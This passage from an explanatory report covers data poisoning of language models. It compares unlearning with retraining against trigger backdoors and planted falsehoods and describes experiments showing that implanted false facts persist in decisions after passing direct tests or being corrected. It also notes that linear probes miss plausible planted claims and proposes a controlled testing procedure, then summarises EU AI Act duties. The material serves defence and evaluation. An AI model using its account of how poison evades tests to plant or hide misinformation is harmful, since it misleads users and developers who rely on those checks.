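Retraining is a fair benchmark only if the developer first removes all the poisoned examples. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that the new model can learn a trigger again from examples that nobody identified. In experiments reported in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, an attacker had manipulated 1 percent of the training data, and removing 80 percent of the manipulated examples and retraining did not eliminate the harm.

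Unlearning can do better than retraining in this situation. In the same study, Selective Synaptic Dampening removed one trigger attack when only 10 percent of the manipulated examples had been identified. The method weakens parameters that matter much more for the known poison than for other data. If the unidentified examples rely on the same parameters, weakening those parameters removes their effect too, much as in absorption. Selective Synaptic Dampening was also among the eight methods that Pawelczyk and colleagues found inadequate, so its success depends on the attack.

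A shared trigger links the poisoned examples, but different false claims from one campaign may have no such link, so weakening the parameters behind the arson story might not affect a story on vaccines. As with screening before training, partly removing a planted fact still helps when true documents are plentiful but does little in a data void.

### What retraining costs

When a small fine-tuning set is poisoned, retraining is often the better choice. In Thota and Nilizadeh's main comparison, estimating influence to flag suspect examples, which both methods require, took 14 minutes. Unlearning those examples took another 14 minutes and gave 85 percent recovery, while retraining without them took 18 minutes and gave complete recovery. The total is therefore 28 minutes for unlearning and 32 for retraining, a much smaller saving than the four- to sixfold one described in the paper's introduction.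 For larger models, the one-time influence calculation took about three hours and each round of unlearning about eight minutes, while retraining took several hours.

Pretraining is different because a developer may not be able to afford a second run. Even the 10 percent budget that Pawelczyk and colleagues allowed would be very large. For a model trained on 11 trillion tokens, it would mean training on another 1.1 trillion. Selective gradient masking, which is applied during the original run, lowers general performance by about 5 percent, and deleting the parameters afterwards takes almost no compute. But the developer has to label some of the suspect material before training starts.

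Splitting the data also reduces the computation needed for retraining, because the developer needs to retrain only the models that received poisoned documents. If 19 documents turn out to be poisoned, at most 19 of 100 models need retraining. If 250 are poisoned and they are spread at random, about 92 models need retraining, so splitting saves very little.

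## Testing whether a model has resisted

Developers usually start testing for a false claim by asking the model about it. A correct answer is weak evidence of resistance, because the claim can still affect the model's summaries or decisions. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on false statements about capital cities, then compared the models' direct answers with their choices in Guess the Capital, a game that depends on the same facts.

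### One round of Guess the Capital

Each round has eight cards: the country's true capital, the false capital from the training data and six other cities. A simple program has to pick the capital, and its only clues come from the trained model, which can't see the whole board. The program asks seven yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?" If the false statements named Berlin as the capital of France, a board could look like this, with "yes" wherever a question includes the city:

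| City | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Berlin | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Madrid | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Rome | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Cairo | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Lima | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Ottawa | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes |
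| Tokyo | no | no | no | no | no | no | no |

A model that always treats Paris as the capital gives the answers in the first row. The program picks the city whose row has the fewest mismatches with the model's answers. Any two rows differ in exactly four places, so if this model gets one answer wrong, Paris has one mismatch and every other city has at least three.

Only questions 1, 2, 5 and 6 have different answers for Paris and Berlin. If the model answers three of these as though Berlin were the capital, the program picks Berlin. If it answers only questions 1 and 2 that way, Paris, Berlin and Madrid tie with two mismatches each, and the program breaks the tie using the model's confidence in its answers. So when the model has only half-learned the falsehood about Berlin, the program can pick Madrid, which looks like an unrelated error.

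### Direct answers and decisions

Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on 1,000 false statements per country, each naming the wrong capital. For each model, they also trained a matched control on the same text with the true capital in those statements. The percentages in the table are averages over five training runs.

| Model | False capital preferred, direct question | False card, control | False card, poisoned | True card, control | True card, poisoned |
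|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 100.0 | 6.9 | 21.3 | 56.5 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 100.0 | 1.6 | 5.6 | 88.7 | 85.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 97.2 | 1.8 | 4.9 | 91.4 | 87.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.4 | 2.4 | 6.8 | 84.7 | 79.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 95.8 | 88.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.6 | 3.1 | 13.4 | 88.1 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 99.6 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 99.4 | 96.1 |
| Kimi Linear 48B | 95.8 | 2.6 | 6.4 | 84.2 | 78.9 |

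The poisoned models preferred the false capital almost every time on direct questions, but its share of rounds won was only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points higher than with the controls. Accuracy usually fell by more than this share rose. Gemma's accuracy fell by 26.4 points, and most of its new errors were cities unrelated to the false statements.

Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because the direct test compares the probabilities of two named cities and counts even a slight preference for the false one as a complete failure. In a related set of runs with the smallest model, the false capital's share of the two probabilities averaged only 0.61. The training text contained 465 true and 1,000 false statements per country, so the simple counting formula gives a similar figure, 1,000/1,465 or 0.68. False statements made up about 35 percent of the training tokens in these runs, which is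 a very heavy dose.

A model can also pass a test on a fact and still be swayed by false statements about it. With 500 false statements per country, the two smallest models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases (11 countries in each of three runs), so a tester would have concluded that they had resisted the misinformation in those cases. Yet those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 rounds in which the smallest model's choice moved from the true capital to the false one, and for 12 of 18 such rounds in the second smallest. Two truthfully trained models differed in this way in only about 3 rounds at the smallest size and 1.5 at the next.

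In the smallest model, the excess of such changes was 6.1 points for facts that passed the direct test and 6.6 for facts that failed, so the direct answer barely helped predict which decisions would change. The probabilities were somewhat more informative, since even for facts that passed, the true capital's average lead in log probability per token had shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15. But the size of the lead did not reliably predict which countries' decisions changed, so a developer still has to test the decisions themselves.

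Small changes in the question can also reverse a test's result. When Tian and Rizoiu asked a poisoned Llama 3.1 8B for the name of a capital, an exact-match check counted 1 false answer in 12. A rule that also accepted full sentences counted 6 in the same answers. Asking the model for a sentence instead produced 11 false answers. Across both prompts, in 10 of the 17 false answers, the model had given the true city a higher probability than the false one in a direct comparison.

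One poisoned Qwen model correctly gave the Chilean peso when asked for the currency of Chile's capital. When it had to name the capital first, it wrote "Berlin" and then "euro". Across 231 such questions to three models, the models gave 63 answers that matched the false capital when they named the capital first, compared with one when they gave only the currency or continent. A test that asks only for short answers may therefore miss a falsehood that appears when the model writes out its steps.

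### Correcting the fact without restoring the decision

Training a model on true statements can correct its answers in direct comparisons without correcting its performance on another task. Tian and Rizoiu gave this training to a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, after false capitals had replaced the true ones in its earlier training text. The corrected models preferred the true capital in 96.4 to 100 percent of direct comparisons. In a card-picking task, however, they picked the right card in only 10.8 percent of rounds, slightly below the 12.5 percent expected from guessing. Models that had never seen the false statements picked the right card in 88.4 percent of rounds after the same training.

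The corrected models did not return to the false capital, which they chose in only 25 of 825 rounds. However, their answers to the yes-or-no questions were nearly random. They answered yes to 50.1 percent of the questions where yes was right and 49.0 percent of those where it was wrong. Before the correction, the same poisoned models had picked the right card in 81 to 94 percent of rounds, so the correction caused most of the loss of accuracy.

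This result comes from only three runs of one small model. When the false statements had appeared beside the true ones instead of replacing them, accuracy fell only from 88.8 to 82.7 percent after correction. Llama and Gemma models lost accuracy after correction even when they had never trained on false statements, so poisoning can't explain their losses. A developer should repeat the decision tests after any repair, since it may have fixed only the answers to the direct questions that guided it.

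Further training on unrelated text did not correct the false answers. After 2,048 updates on text that did not mention the countries, their number had risen from 121 to 146 out of 165.

### A false story without its number

Tian and Rizoiu also trained a model on the Facebook posts about arson in the Australian bushfires, and trained other copies on corrected versions of the posts or on neutral text. They ran the training three times for each dataset and gave each resulting model the same 12 requests for summaries, opinions and public briefings.

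In 15 of 36 answers, the models trained on the false posts asserted that police had arrested people for arson. Models trained on the corrected posts did so in 3 of 36 answers, and models trained on neutral text did so in 1 of 36. Ten of the 12 requests never mentioned arson, and answers to those 10 contained 13 of the 15 false assertions.

Only 7 of the 15 false accounts repeated the number 183. Others gave 13 or 133, so a tester who searched for "183" would have missed more than half of the false accounts. A second experiment varied the number and the legal wording separately. When passages gave the correct number, 24, but used the phrase "arrests for arson", 58 percent of answers falsely claimed there had been arrests. When passages gave 183 but correctly described charges, no answers made that false claim, although 42 percent repeated the number.

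The model also did not make better decisions when it gave the false number less often. The researchers asked it how many people police had charged over deliberately lit fires, and a fixed rule checked whether each answer exceeded 50 and whether it exceeded 100. Between two points in training on the false posts, answers of 183 fell from 22 of 48 to 3 of 48, but wrong decisions rose from 78 of 96 to 86 of 96. Most of the answers that had been 183 became 133, which is still above both limits.

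Some of these errors had other causes, since wrong decisions also reached 68 of 96 after neutral training and 48 of 96 after corrected posts. No version ended up giving the true number. According to the appendix, the model has only 1.5 billion parameters, and the number of false assertions varied from 2 to 8 out of 12 between training runs. The results are good evidence that a story can persist in a model after its number is gone, but they do not show how often this happens in larger models.

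### Why a test needs a matched control

Any further training can change a model, including training on true text. Tian and Rizoiu measured this with MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on a false claim about a capital city or on the false claim that the spleen is on the right side of the body. They trained matched controls on the true versions.

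| Test | Original model | After true text | After false text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital, no worked examples | 77.35% | 73.28% | 72.97% |
| Spleen, no worked examples | 77.35% | 69.56% | 69.35% |
| Capital, five worked examples | 72.07% | 73.24% | 72.08% |

The model trained on text containing the false capital scored 4.4 points lower than the original model. A control trained on true text scored 4.1 points lower, and the 0.3-point difference between the two is small enough to be chance. With five worked examples in the prompt, the poisoned model scored the same as the original, but the control scored 1.2 points higher than both. A developer who compared the poisoned model only with the original might wrongly conclude that the falsehood did no harm.

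One control is not enough, because training runs vary. In another run of the capital experiment, the truthful control's score dropped to 61.1 percent, which made the poisoned model look 10 points better. A second control also shows how often two clean models disagree, and only changes beyond that level count as effects of the poison.

Controls can also show that a test has stopped working. After truthful training, Llama answered all 12 direct questions correctly but replied to all 768 decision questions by repeating a passage from its training text. Without the control, the same failure in the poisoned model would have looked like damage from the falsehoods.

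MMLU was almost useless for finding the planted claim. Only six of its questions mention the spleen, and only two of those concern the spleen's location. The poisoned model answered both correctly, even though it preferred the false answer in all 12 targeted comparisons.

To test a defence, a developer needs at least four models: with and without the defence, each trained on false text and on matched true text. The benefit is then

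benefit = (F − T without the defence) − (F − T with the defence)

where F is the rate of false answers after false text and T is the rate after true text. Suppose the rates are 40 and 5 percent without the defence, and 15 and 3 percent with it. The defence has cut the effect of the poison from 35 points to 12, a benefit of 23 points. Comparing only the two poisoned models would give 25, because it credits the defence with errors that had nothing to do with the poison.

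### How firmly a model holds a claim

A model might repeat a claim when asked but drop it at the first objection. To test for this, Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and measured what they call belief depth. The facts ranged from plausible news events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

One test of generality used tasks that never stated the false claim. A model taught a false baking temperature, for example, had to estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. The false claims affected both these estimates and practical tasks, though the most absurd ones had less effect.

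Differences in the training text may explain why this result seems to conflict with the small changes in Guess the Capital. The capitals experiment repeated a few sentence templates. Slocum and colleagues used many kinds of documents that built a detailed story around each claim, and they found that this variety was a major reason the claims spread. A propaganda campaign that publishes many different articles is probably closer to their documents.

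Researchers tested how well planted claims held up to challenge by telling the model that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles. They also had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. Most claims survived, except some of the most absurd, but a model that had only been instructed to believe a claim often gave it up. These challenges therefore help a tester distinguish a claim learned in training from one the model is merely acting out. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters showed no consistent improvement when it reasoned for up to 1,200 tokens.

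A model could also pass one challenge and fail another. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text.

The researchers examined the model's internal representations with linear probes, simple classifiers meant to distinguish true statements from false ones using the model's activations. A standard probe classified most implanted claims as true. But it did the same when the model had only been told to believe them, so its classifications are poor evidence of how the model will behave under pressure.

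Researchers trained a stricter probe on a mixture of implanted and ordinary facts, then tested it on facts it had not seen. It caught most of the false claims but missed the most plausible ones, including every claim about an event dated after the model's original training data ended. New events are an obvious subject for planted misinformation, so a clean result is least reliable for the claims a developer most needs to check. Even when a probe separates implanted claims from real ones, it may be detecting the style of the training documents rather than any doubt the model has about the claims.

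### A combined test procedure

These experiments suggest a sequence of tests, and most of it also suits discriminatory patterns.

| Test | For a false claim | For a discriminatory pattern | Failure it detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched training | Train controls on equivalent true text | Train controls on the same text without the hostile or skewed content | Blaming the data for effects of any further training |
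| Direct questions | Vary the wording; record answers and probabilities | Name the group; compare paired sentences | Open repetition, and shifts too small to change the answer |
| Free writing | Request briefings without mentioning the claim | Request stories and job references | False stories with altered details; stereotypes that short answers hide |
| Decisions | Apply a fixed rule to the model's answers | Compare scores for applications that differ only in the group | Harmful choices despite acceptable answers |
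| Indirect cues | Request estimates that depend on the fact | Replace the group's name with a dialect or another proxy | Effects that appear only when the claim or group goes unmentioned |
| Challenge | Argue with the model; ask it to check its own answer | Restore any special instructions used in training | Claims that survive scrutiny; behaviour that a prompt can revive |
| Legitimate cases | Include true claims and questions about the rumour | Include statistics, history and medicine | Blanket rejection and overcorrection |
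| Retesting | Repeat after each repair or update | Repeat after each repair or update | Damage from the repair; effects that return |

The decision test should record what the model does, because models often act on messages they have rated as untrustworthy. For discriminatory patterns, the developer should test decisions close to the intended use, since common bias measures often disagree about which models are most biased. A test of a hiring tool, for instance, should compare the scores that job applications receive across groups, both when the application names the applicant's group and when dialect suggests it.

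Testing a defence also requires planted claims whose effect on the model the developer can trace. Invented claims about obscure subjects work well for this, together with some false claims about well-known facts. The developer should keep some claims and wordings secret until the end, or the defence may be tuned to the test.

The number of answers matters as well. If n independent answers contain no failures, the highest failure rate that remains reasonably likely (at 95 percent confidence) is

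1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model gives no failing answers out of 12, the one-sided 95 percent upper limit on its failure rate is still 22 percent. With none out of 300, the limit is 1 percent. These limits assume independent answers, but repeated answers from one model are not fully independent, and even 300 of them are weak evidence of how another training run would turn out. To test for discriminatory patterns, testers need enough pairs of prompts for each group and cue.

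### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act will require some checks for bias and poisoning, but only for high-risk systems. These include systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 10* requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors for the system's intended purpose. Developers' data practices must also cover where the data came from and any gaps that prevent compliance.

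Article 15 of the Act, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires measures, where appropriate, against the manipulation of training data. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, this duty also covers poisoned pretrained components, so it can apply to a language model built into a hiring tool. If a system keeps learning after release, its developer must reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later operations, as happens when police use a model's predictions to decide where to patrol.

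Article 15 asks the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, but neither article prescribes a particular test or maximum failure rate. iTeh's *prEN 18282* describes a draft European standard that covers measures against data poisoning in almost the same words as the Act.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them partly because the technical standards were late. The dates now in force are:

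| High-risk systems | Articles 10 and 15 apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

Systems on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

The amendments also made two changes that affect testing. Under strict conditions, developers and users of other AI systems and models can now also process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. This makes it easier to compare results between groups. A high-risk system that meets certain conditions in a separate EU law on the cybersecurity of digital products will count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15.

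General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate rules. These rules have applied since 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) identifies Article 55 as the relevant provision for general-purpose models with systemic risk. Articles 10 and 15 apply to a chatbot's model only when it is part of a high-risk system.
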